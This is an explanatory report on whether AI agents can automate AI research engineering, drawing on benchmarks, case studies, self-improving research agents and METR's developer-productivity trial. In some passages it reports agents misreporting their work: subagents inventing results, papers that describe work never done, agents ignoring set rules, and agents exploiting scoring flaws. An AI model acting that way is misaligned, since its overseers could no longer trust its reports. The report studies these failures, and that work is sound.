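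GPT-5 allows a fairly direct check, since it solved 11 of 12 problems at the ICPC and 23% of the tasks in the launch tests of SWE-bench Pro. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because at the ICPC GPT-5 could attempt each problem several times while a stronger model chose among the results, and many of Pro's tasks were broken. But even with a better set-up, GPT-5 solved fewer than half of Pro's public tasks. It was evidently much better at writing a short program for a fully stated problem than at changing a large body of other people's code.

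Newer models did far better on Pro within a year. A forecaster would have been about right to conclude from the medals that models would soon do well on other programming tasks with automatic tests, but too early in concluding that they could soon take over a research engineer's job. In October 2026, after OpenAI's system had beaten the world's best programmers in both AtCoder divisions, the company estimated that its agents still needed human help with more than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks.

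## Research-engineering tests scored against human experts

A more direct way to test whether agents could take over research engineering is to give them and human experts the same research-engineering problems. The agent gets a machine-learning problem, some computing power and a time limit, and a program usually scores the result. In the first such tests, agents started fast, but people made better use of long sessions. By 2026 the best agents could keep improving a result for more than a week, and some of the tests had become too easy to be informative.

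### RE-Bench

METR's RE-Bench (2024) consists of seven machine-learning engineering problems. Each comes with a starting solution, which scores 0, and METR has a better reference solution, which scores 1. Agents and human experts work on the same problems under the same time limits.

Suppose the problem is to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. The starting script takes 300 seconds and the reference takes 100. On a simple linear scale,

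score = (starting time − new time) / (starting time − reference time).

An engineer who gets the script down to 200 seconds scores 0.5, and one who gets it down to 80 seconds scores 1.1, since a contestant can beat the reference. She would probably begin by measuring where the time goes. If the chips sit idle while the script reads its data, she can load the next batch in advance. Because the quickest way to shorten training is to skip some of it, she runs the script again after each change and checks that the model still learns what it should.

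This is closer to her real job than a SWE-bench task, because she has no written issue describing the problem and has to choose each change from the results of the last one. Partial progress also raises the score. But a score of 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that half the work is done, because the first savings are usually the easiest to find.

METR compared people and agents at 2, 8 and 32 hours, and the people gained more from the extra time. One likely reason is that people take longer to get started. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete, largely because they often write the code in one go and need to look up less. A human expert can spend much of a two-hour session reading unfamiliar code and waiting for a first run to finish. By the eighth hour, the expert knows the code and has seen several ideas fail. A 2024 agent had probably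 tried its best ideas early and was poor at using a failed experiment to choose the next one.

A score at a single time limit can therefore mislead in either direction, and how steeply the score rises with more time matters at least as much. This also affects forecasts, since Lifland and Jurkovic based one of theirs on when agents would saturate RE-Bench. METR has since included RE-Bench problems in the tasks it uses to measure time horizons.

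### Kaggle competitions and replicated papers

MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in 2024, uses 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given set of data. The agent's entry gets the medal it would have earned on the human leaderboard. In the first results, the best agent, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, won at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. The leaderboards allow a comparison with thousands of people at almost no cost, but the comparison is rough because the human teams often had months while the agents had 24 hours, and the agents' training data may have included winning solutions.

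OpenAI's PaperBench, from 2025, tests whether agents can replicate 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference by writing the code from scratch and reproducing the main results. A language model grades the work against checklists totaling 8,316 items. The best agent in the first results scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were pursuing machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. o1 was ahead at first, but the people overtook it after about a day.

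In 2026, Chan and colleagues listed both tests among the benchmarks with rapidly improving results. They added that it is unclear how directly these gains make researchers more productive.

### A week on the NanoGPT speedrun

The clearest recent evidence on how agents use long sessions comes from the NanoGPT speedrun. NanoGPT is a small public program for training a language model, and speedrun participants compete to reach a fixed quality with as little training as possible. In *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the AI company Prime Intellect had 18 models work without human help, in 153 runs, on a version focused on the optimizer, the rule that sets how training adjusts a model after each batch of text.

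Prime Intellect reports the share of a gap that the agent closed. Its published figures imply that the gap runs from about 3,290 training steps to 2,600, so the scale works like RE-Bench's. The table shows each model's best result. The 24-hour percentages are calculated from the step counts.

| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Best result | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 81.7% | 8.7 |
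| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 26.8% | 2.0 |

Fable 5 made half of its progress after the first day, whereas the agents of 2024 got relatively little out of long sessions. The models' ranking also changed after the first day. At 24 hours, Sonnet 5 was slightly ahead of Kimi K3 and well ahead of Opus 4.8, but Kimi K3 and Opus 4.8 both finished far above it. Some of this may be due to luck or different stopping times, since these are the best of several runs and the runs differ in length.

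The table doesn't include human results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites Prime Intellect's report that agents beat its human baseline on the NanoGPT speedrun. It also lists an experiment in which agents beat a human baseline at using weaker models to train stronger ones. So by the summer of 2026, agents had passed the human baseline on at least some well-defined research problems.

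Equal time limits are a poor measure of cost when an agent can run for a week and use a lot of computing power. METR (2026) proposed comparing people and agents by money instead, counting labour, experiments and the price of running the model. If H(c) is the result people achieve with a budget of c dollars and A(c) is the result agents achieve, the "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which H(c) = A(c). Agents get better results than people below that budget and worse results above it. For the NanoGPT speedrun, METR estimated that each further 1% of improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the agents' early results were underwhelming, though the newest models could change that.

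METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this mainly on the model's strong performance on a "budget" version of the speedrun, along with a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic could review and edit METR's text, but METR drafted it and approved the final version.

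### Anthropic's own research tasks

AI companies also run private tests of this kind. Anthropic reports its results in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. Its tasks have included speeding up the training of a small language model and speeding up a kernel, a low-level program that runs on AI chips. A model passes when its result reaches a threshold, which Anthropic expresses as the hours an expert would need to match it.

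In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's automated tests of this kind, so it could no longer use them as evidence that a model lacked dangerous research abilities. In April it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had passed two of three tasks that would take a human expert more than 40 hours.

In October, however, OpenAI estimated that its agents still needed help with most of the company's four-to-eight-hour research tasks. That estimate and the kernel result involve different companies and models, so they don't strictly conflict, but the kind of task probably explains much of the gap. A kernel is short, and a computer can time each new version in moments, so an agent can try hundreds of versions in the time a person needs for a few, much as Sakana AI's agent did at AtCoder. Forty hours of human work on a kernel may be far easier for an agent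 than six hours of tracking down a fault in a training system, so the kernel result doesn't show that the model could do an engineer's work for a week.

### METR's update of November 2026

METR's update of 20 November tried to measure this difference. Kinniment and colleagues evaluated publicly available models on abilities relevant to the speed of AI research. Newsroom America reports that METR added tasks to its usual timed set that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks that call for judgement.

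Progress on some abilities was still exponential, but the models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding. METR's staff rejected every evaluation that the models designed. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI researchers need a similar skill when they read a colleague's proposal, because they have to judge an argument without an answer key. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks and who co-wrote the study by Kirgis and colleagues, welcomed the more creative tests and said the weakness on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him.

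According to the update's title, these abilities are getting harder to measure, and much of the difficulty is in measuring human performance. For most of its earlier tasks, METR used the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. Timing experts on long tasks is very expensive, which is probably why METR has so few human times for them. Three attempts at each of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more would take at least 744 hours of expert time.

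ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to test how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. METR's method leaves out people who tried a task and failed, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. Taking these failures into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to about 28 hours.

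METR may also have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, a possibility ErnestScribbler couldn't test. If it did, the recorded times understate how much harder those tasks are, and the horizon has been growing faster than METR's chart shows.

Fithian found that human time is a poor guide to how difficult a task is for an AI when the task takes people between 2 and 30 minutes, but that on longer tasks each doubling of human time adds roughly the same amount of difficulty. This is fairly reassuring about using human time for long tasks, although those tasks have the fewest measurements. Open-ended work is hard to score even before human time is considered, because someone has to read each answer and judge its quality.

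Forecasters can therefore be fairly confident in METR's finding that AI abilities are growing quickly, but much less confident in any claim that a model can now do tasks of a particular length.

### Scored goals, clean set-ups and small models

An agent that closes most of the gap on the speedrun has spent days running experiments, reading the results and deciding what to try next, an ability that SWE-bench couldn't establish. Such an agent has done a good part of the implementation work that Kokotajlo and Lifland distinguish from choosing what to study.

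But the test's makers had already chosen the goal and turned it into a number. METR's review of SWE-bench patches showed that even in ordinary programming, code that passes its tests may not be good enough to use. METR's *Research Update* (2025) estimated that four attempts by an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which had passed the tests of two open-source projects, still needed about 26 minutes of repairs on average. That is about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original programmers took for a typical task, so the agent's unfinished work might still have saved someone time. The sample is tiny and the model is old. In research, more of the work can be left undone. When Kirgis and colleagues gave agents an open research question, the agents did all the engineering but made little progress on the question itself.

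The test conditions are also cleaner than those in a real laboratory. METR designs its time-horizon tasks to be self-contained, and it found that agents did worse on messier ones. The engineer's faulty data pipeline, by contrast, was part of a system that other people had built and were still changing. An agent in a test has no colleagues to consult and can't delay anyone else's experiments.

Colleagues also matter because AI companies mostly use agents alongside people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) adapts the fixed-task design to this arrangement. In a small pilot, METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is the gain from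 using the newer model instead of the older one, as the pilot didn't compare either model with working without AI. The result also covers only one kind of task, which is unusually favourable because anyone can tell at once whether a script has become faster.

The last big difference is scale. The speedrun trains a model at about the level of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, so an agent can run many trials. Some improvements that work at that size disappear in larger models, and a company can only find out which ones by paying for larger runs. An agent that excels at the speedrun could therefore produce promising ideas much faster than the company could test them. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that new data may not settle disagreements about automated AI research, because people start from different assumptions about how that research works. Forecasters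 who think small experiments are a good guide to large ones will find the speedrun results alarming, while those who think progress depends mainly on a few very expensive runs can accept the same results and expect little to change.

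## What research engineering needs besides coding

In most tests so far, someone had already set the goal and decided how to score it. Sceptics about automated AI research think such tests leave out much of a research engineer's job. Research engineers also have to choose experiments well, work from vague goals, notice wrong results when no test fails, keep a long project coherent and know their company's private code. Agents' work since 2025 has settled many of the doubts about whether they can handle large, unfamiliar codebases. But they failed in 2026 when researchers gave them open questions, and on one test of research taste a leading model did only somewhat better than chance.

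### Three sceptical arguments

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained why he expected automating AI research to take longer than many forecasters did. He was building nanochat, a small program for training a chatbot, and had found agents worse at this work than at other programming. "They're not very good at code that has never been written before," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in an exchange reproduced in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*. People building better models are trying to write such code. Patel asked whether this was surprising, since papers probably already described the techniques Karpathy was adding.

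The forecasting company FutureSearch made a more practical argument. It worked on the AI 2027 timelines forecast with Lifland and Jurkovic, but expected a superhuman coder years later than they did. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, by Schwarz, explains where they disagreed. Both sides started from an imagined agent that could do realistic research-coding tasks of about eight hours and 500 lines of code in a controlled environment, then estimated how many months it would take to overcome each remaining obstacle.

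| Obstacle | AI Futures | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000 | 3 months | 11 months |
| Working without tests, from a vague description | 4.5 months | 18.3 months |
| Making the agents cheap and fast enough | 6.5 months | 13.5 months |
| Other difficulties, chiefly coordination among agents | 4.3 months | 14.7 months |

If developers had to overcome these one after another, FutureSearch's figures would add more than three years to the forecast. The biggest disagreement was about missing tests and vague descriptions. Schwarz reasoned that developers need examples of good work, or a way of checking the AI's attempts, before they can train it. If a job takes people six months, and producing or checking an example takes as long, developers will struggle to build an AI for that job in much less than six months. In *AI 2027, 6 Months Later* (2025), FutureSearch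 conceded that AI experts would find Karpathy's argument against short timelines better than its own.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use easily verified tasks, so on this view those tests mislead forecasters about the whole job.

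### Large and unfamiliar codebases

By March 2026, however, Karpathy had not written a line of code in months (Ma, 2026, *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months*). He said the change came in December 2025, only two months after the interview. This doesn't quite refute what he said in the interview, because agents could write all of a programmer's code and still be unable to write anything truly new. But when Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions in 2026, the agents wrote and ran hundreds of experiments without needing help with the research code.

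Task size has also been less of an obstacle than Schwarz feared, at least when the work is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons on such tasks are about 20 times as long as on METR's, while its author had expected only four times. An agent can write its own tests for a huge job and then spend a very long time improving its solution against them.

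Redwood Research estimates that agents' time horizon on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies is a half to a third of their horizon on METR's tasks, which would make it 40 to 60 times shorter than their horizon on easily checked tasks. Tacit knowledge probably explains some of the difference. An engineer who has worked on a training system for two years knows which measurements nobody trusts and why a strange setting has to stay as it is. She finishes a job sooner than a newcomer would, so the job counts as a shorter task, but the agent still has to learn the system.

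It is hard to measure how much tacit knowledge matters, because outsiders rarely have access to both the private code and the people who understand it. Still, a factor of two or three isn't enormous when time horizons have been doubling in well under a year. Redwood Research also didn't think this gap was growing quickly.

### Two open research questions

Schwarz worried most about vague goals, and the two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues from the summer of 2026 test agents on something close to that. The researchers had an agent try to answer the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't have memorised the answer or found it online, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

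One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect distribution shift in models that make predictions from tables. Distribution shift occurs when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had a virtual machine, the open web, credits for AI chips and $3,000 for model calls. It could delegate work to other agents and send its drafts to several AI reviewers. It had five days, which the researchers later extended to six.

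The agents worked almost alone. The researchers repaired a bug in the harness, extended the deadline when the agents handed in drafts that their own reviewer had rejected, and asked for a more readable rewrite. They gave no hints about either question.

The agents did all the engineering. They debugged their chips and software, used hundreds of hours of chip time and collected outside reviews by email. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The researchers who wrote the papers were impressed by the literature reviews, and saw something like their own early ideas in the agents' first hypotheses.

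But the original researchers rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on distribution shift 1 out of 6. The distribution-shift agent had considered six approaches and dismissed them all within 14 hours, based on small experiments with artificial shifts in the data. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of starting again it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original study, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The personas agent had planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. According to David Africa, who graded that paper, its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

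Two cases are too few to show how often agents would fail, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they found nothing, which may have pushed them towards negative results. A shortage of resources doesn't seem to explain the failure. The original researchers had months and much more computing power, but both agents left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the distribution-shift study with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, the agent used better data but again ran weak experiments and found nothing new.

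A stronger model might have done better. The researchers couldn't test Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had restricted what it would do in frontier AI research. They disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan worked on the study, so their essay isn't independent support for these results.

The case studies also don't show that the gap is growing, because that would take measurements at two different times. Redwood Research's estimates suggest that agents have improved especially fast on easily checked work, while the gap between METR's tasks and ordinary company work has stayed roughly the same. That is a widening gap of a kind, but it doesn't imply that agents have stopped improving at open-ended work.

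How much this matters for research engineering depends on how often engineers face such questions. A research engineer may rarely have to come up with a publishable idea. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the progress at leading companies comes from open-ended research and how much from improving performance on known measures.

### Noticing that a result is wrong

A slightly low count led the engineer to the fault in her data pipeline, even though no test had failed. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that agents can recognise a failed approach just by trying to raise a score. The evidence on whether agents notice errors is mixed.

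In the case studies, the agents were fairly careful with facts. Subagents made up or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. When one experiment briefly seemed to overturn the distribution-shift agent's main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake.

A larger study, *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), found much more carelessness. It collected 15 follow-up projects in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry from scientists, most of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories. Each scientist proposed an unpublished direction and set conditions that a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents attempted every project, and they were given all the conditions and no time limit. None of the 135 papers met all of its conditions, and 114 failed an integrity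 check. Most often, a paper that failed the check described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records.

One bad item was enough to fail a paper on the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol and four for Claude Opus 5.5. The other six agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra also did the grading, so its own score deserves some suspicion. If that ranking is roughly right, developers can reduce this kind of carelessness.

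Models often find errors when told to look for them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes an agent that built tests for other AI systems. In one case, the agent left the answers in files that the system being tested could read. In another, it cited a textbook chapter, but the file it had saved was a copy of a university's home page. The same model caught both mistakes when working as a reviewer with different instructions.

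The AI reviewers in the case studies also raised many of the human graders' objections. But they listed the fatal flaws among many minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. It also isn't clear whether these reviewers could tell good papers from bad ones, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

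Li and colleagues' agent also built a test from real faults that quietly make a model worse but let its training run finish. Some early versions used well-known bugs, and the models that attempted them scored close to the maximum. Even in the harder versions, the model is told that there is a bug to fix. The engineer had no such warning on Tuesday, and a company can't easily ask an agent to check everything, because each check takes time and computing power. So a narrower form of the sceptics' claim survives. Agents can find many errors when asked, but nobody has shown that they reliably know when to start looking or which objection should stop the project.

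### Keeping a long project coherent

Schwarz noted that each of his obstacles also involves longer tasks, and in the case studies the agents lost track of their instructions. They acknowledged rules about how long to explore and later ignored them. Both final papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without a review. Each agent had a credit for one review by the best AI reviewing tool available, and one never used it. Kirgis and colleagues attributed some of this to the harness, which can lose instructions when it shortens the history.

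The agents were also poor at managing time and money. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. GPT-5.6 Sol spent nearly all of its $3,000 in two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper.

But agents can work productively for longer than this. In the NanoGPT speedrun, Claude Fable 5 was still improving its result after more than a week. It had a score to guide it, and an agent with a score can forget most of what it has tried as long as it keeps the best version so far. In an open-ended project without a score, an agent has to remember why it abandoned an idea and what would make the idea worth trying again. The claim that agents can't sustain long projects is therefore still fairly strong for projects of this kind, though it is much weaker than it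 was in 2025 for projects with a score.

### Whether models can learn research taste

Research taste matters in these forecasts because, as *TastyBench* puts it, a model with good taste gets more insight from the same amount of computing. Taste is hard to measure because nobody knows how the experiments that researchers rejected would have turned out, so each test has to use a proxy measure.

One way to test a model's research judgement is to compare it with that of experienced researchers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked researchers to compare pairs of proposals for AI safety research. They discussed their disagreements and could then revise their scores, and the benchmark kept only the 92 pairs on which they felt strongly. A human researcher would agree with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The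 model therefore had some of the researchers' judgement, but its margin over chance was well under half of a human researcher's. Nobody carried out the projects to see which ones worked, so the researchers could all have been wrong.

Other tests compare AI predictions with actual results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* (2025) describes a system that predicts which of two research ideas will do better on a set of benchmarks. On 35 unpublished ideas that other researchers had already tried out, it was right 63.6% of the time, though the sample is small and the system is old. *Can AI Predict Which Scientific Ideas Will Succeed?* (2026) uses a much larger benchmark of 4,760 events from the history of science. It reports that leading models were fairly good at telling promising directions from dead ends but poor at predicting whether and when a line of research would reach a conclusion,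 and that more training data didn't solve the problem.

Models do better on smaller decisions. In *BlackBoxQuery BBQ-Bench*, Wu, Zhang and Zhang asked people and models to identify a hidden mathematical function by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs. Recent models beat the human participants, although every question had a definite answer and took almost no effort to ask. According to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, Anthropic also compared the next steps that models proposed during real research sessions with the human researchers' own. Claude Opus 4.7's proposal was better in 50% of cases and Claude Mythos's in 60%. How much these figures mean depends heavily on who judged the proposals and how Anthropic picked the sessions.

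A model can thus be as good as a researcher at choosing the next step and still be much worse at choosing between whole projects. This difference would make sense if models learn taste from feedback. Developers can collect many examples of next steps because these often succeed or fail within hours, whereas a research programme may take a year to show whether it worked.

Optimists reply that taste can be learned, and that the rise from 50% to 60% is what they would expect. Kirgis and colleagues note that a program that could reliably judge research would give developers a reward for reinforcement learning. When a reader complained that Anthropic could use *TASTE* in this way, one of its makers answered that it was unclear how well training on one such benchmark would carry over to others, and that models would probably be much stronger already if this were easy. A model trained on researchers'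 preferences might also learn their prejudices. Taste has lagged behind coding, as the sceptics predicted, but the tests give no reason to think that it cannot be trained.

### Cheap trials instead of judgement

Agents might also not need much taste. If an agent can try 100 ideas, it doesn't need to know in advance which one is good. Karpathy himself published such an agent, Autoresearch, in 2026. It changes some training code, runs the code and keeps the change only if the score improves.

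*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam et al., 2026) compared Autoresearch with five more elaborate agents on 18 machine-learning problems. All six used the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same tools for editing and running code, so they differed only in how they decided what to try next. Each agent had 100 trials per problem. Scores measure the improvement over the starting program as a fraction of the distance between the worst and best possible results. Autoresearch averaged 0.192. The best of the other agents averaged only 0.193, although it kept a tree of alternative versions and a journal of what it had learned.

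The simple method worked well on problems where many small changes help, but it got stuck where few do. On those problems, agents that kept several lines of work open tended to do better. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts like Autoresearch and branches out when progress stalls, and it beat all six. So part of what looks like judgement may be a simple rule about when to stop refining one approach. Such a rule could have helped the agents in the case studies, but they had no score to show that they had stalled.

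The problems in FML-bench suit this approach because a trial takes at most 40 minutes on one chip. When trials need more compute, an agent has to choose among its ideas. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice with an agent that had 24 hours of chip time for each of 20 machine-learning tasks. At each step the agent drafted 15 possible changes and could run only one. On a scale where 1 is the best published result, it averaged 0.684 when it picked at random. The average rose to 0.711 when a language model read the candidates and chose, and to 0.729 when the model could also run small pilot experiments first. With either kind of help, the agent needed only about 15 hours to match its 24-hour score from random picks.

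Foster and colleagues also calculated that the agent would have scored 0.748 if it had picked the candidate that scored best when run at each step. Pilot experiments therefore provided about 70% of the benefit of perfect choice. But even perfect choice raised the score by less than a tenth. Perhaps taste matters less than the sceptics believe, or perhaps one model's 15 suggestions were too similar for the choice to matter much, and a human researcher with good taste might have suggested something that wasn't among them.

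### Agents that improve research agents

Trial and error can also improve the agent itself. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe a system called AIDE², which has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a set of problems in machine learning, algorithm design and the design of AI agents. It has a fixed budget in dollars for each problem and sees one set of scores as it works. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code, tests the new version on all the problems and keeps it if its grade is the best so far. The grade is a plain average,

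g(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T,

where T is the number of problems and r₁ to r_T are the scores of agent a's final solutions on data that it never saw. Because the budget is fixed, a version can't raise its grade by spending more. The hidden data make it harder to raise the grade by exploiting quirks in the visible scores.

Over eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. This beat the 0.749 scored by a research agent that staff at Weco AI, the company behind the study, had developed over two years. In two further runs, the system accepted only two and four rewrites.

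The gains carried over to four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection, where the final version matched or beat Weco's human-made agent. Some of the largest gains were in weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the original set. On a separate group of programming tasks, the rate at which the agent exploited flaws in the scoring fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-made agent, although nobody had selected for that. An earlier version did better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks, so not every accepted rewrite improved results on every benchmark.

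This is good evidence that an agent can do a kind of AI research that companies pay people to do, but weaker evidence for a self-reinforcing process of improvement. Throughout the eight-day run, the outer agent was Weco's human-made one rather than any of the improved versions it produced. When Srikanth and colleagues put an improved version in that role, it kept finding improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it was better at finding them than the original. The language models inside both loops also stayed the same, so the system improved only the harness. Someone had defined a score for every problem, so AIDE² provides little evidence about vague goals. But the accepted rewrites included a new search method and new ways of managing memory, which is evidence against the idea that agents can only tune other people's designs.

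### People supplying the direction

Companies can already use agents that lack good taste, because their researchers can decide what to do and let the agents do the rest. The paper on the 4,760-event benchmark recommends roughly this division of work, with AI generating hypotheses, weeding out weak ones and speeding up routine work while people decide where to invest time and money.

How well this works depends on how much direction the agents need. Li and colleagues varied how much help a person gave their test-building agent. A good test is hard, so lower scores for the models taking it mean the agent did better. When the agent worked alone and chose its own subject, Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, so the test was nearly useless. When a one-sentence instruction told the agent to test whether AI can tell if an author's reply answers a reviewer's criticism, Opus 5 scored 83.1. Adding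 a detailed specification and selected source material lowered that to 65.9. On another subject, whether AI avoids proposing ideas that have already failed, the same additions lowered the score only from 90.7 to 84.4.

These are single runs with ten questions per test, and the agent working alone had picked a different subject, so the exact differences don't mean much. But the results fit METR's experience, reported by Newsroom America, that none of the evaluations AI models designed for it were useful. They also suggest that a sentence of guidance isn't enough. Someone had to decide how the test should work and find the material for it, which is a large part of a test designer's job. In a further experiment, the agent also made a harder test when a person advised it halfway through the work than when it worked alone.

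If agents need this much direction, a company can give them much of its engineering and still have researchers who spend all their time writing specifications and checking the agents' work. That wouldn't necessarily delay the Automated Coder, since its definition leaves the choice of research to people. Poor taste is mainly an obstacle to the Superhuman AI Researcher. Vague goals and unnoticed errors are obstacles to both, because a company that laid off its engineers would still need someone to turn a researcher's half-formed idea into a task an agent can do, and to notice when a count looks slightly low.

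## Randomized trials of how far AI speeds up developers

How much agents speed people up matters as long as people direct the agents and check their work. In a 2025 randomized trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had saved them time. A follow-up with newer tools suggested a speed-up, but by then so many developers were unwilling to do half of their work without AI that METR no longer trusted the method.

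### METR's 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real bug fixes and features they wanted to work on, splitting up anything likely to take more than two hours, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid generative AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on corrections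 after another developer had reviewed the code.

They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Because some tasks are much longer than others, METR used the forecasts to adjust for difficulty:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The term ε is whatever the forecast and AI don't explain. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, which came to 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Nobody had expected this:

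| | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

For a task that takes 100 minutes by hand, the developers thought AI had cut the time to about 80 minutes, but it had actually increased it to about 119. They were reasonably good at judging tasks in general, since their forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI.

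Work with AI may have felt faster because it was easier. In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible. Some said the work took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

A survey would therefore have recorded a gain here. A benchmark could also have overstated AI's benefit, because it scores what an agent produces and leaves out the time a person spends instructing it and fixing its work. Only a comparison with similar tasks done without AI shows whether it saved the person time. Random assignment keeps developers from using AI only on the tasks that suit it.

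### Explanations and objections

METR looked into 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some evidence for five. Developers' optimism may have led them to use AI where it didn't help. They also knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best. The other three explanations are that the projects were large and complex, that much of the knowledge about them was unwritten, and that the AI's output was unreliable. Developers accepted less than 44% of what Cursor generated. These comparisons divide a small sample into even smaller groups, and METR warns against relying on any one of them.

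A fair objection is that few programmers know their code this well. METR agrees that AI might have sped up the same people on new or unfamiliar projects. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, programmers with an AI assistant finished a simple web server 56% faster. One developer in METR's trial thought a task with an unfamiliar tool would have taken three hours longer without AI.

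The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody seemed to improve over the first 50 hours of use. This is evidence against another objection, that the developers hadn't learned to use the tools. Only one developer had reported more than 50 hours of experience, and that developer appeared to be faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. Including this developer's tasks reduces the apparent speed-up among experienced users from about 25% to about zero, but two developers are too few to show whether long practice helps.

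The projects' high standards probably also made AI less useful. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-written code, and more than half often had to make major changes to it. Becker and colleagues found early evidence that agents could often get the main function of a task right but left out tests and documentation. Someone who needed only working code might have saved time with the same output.

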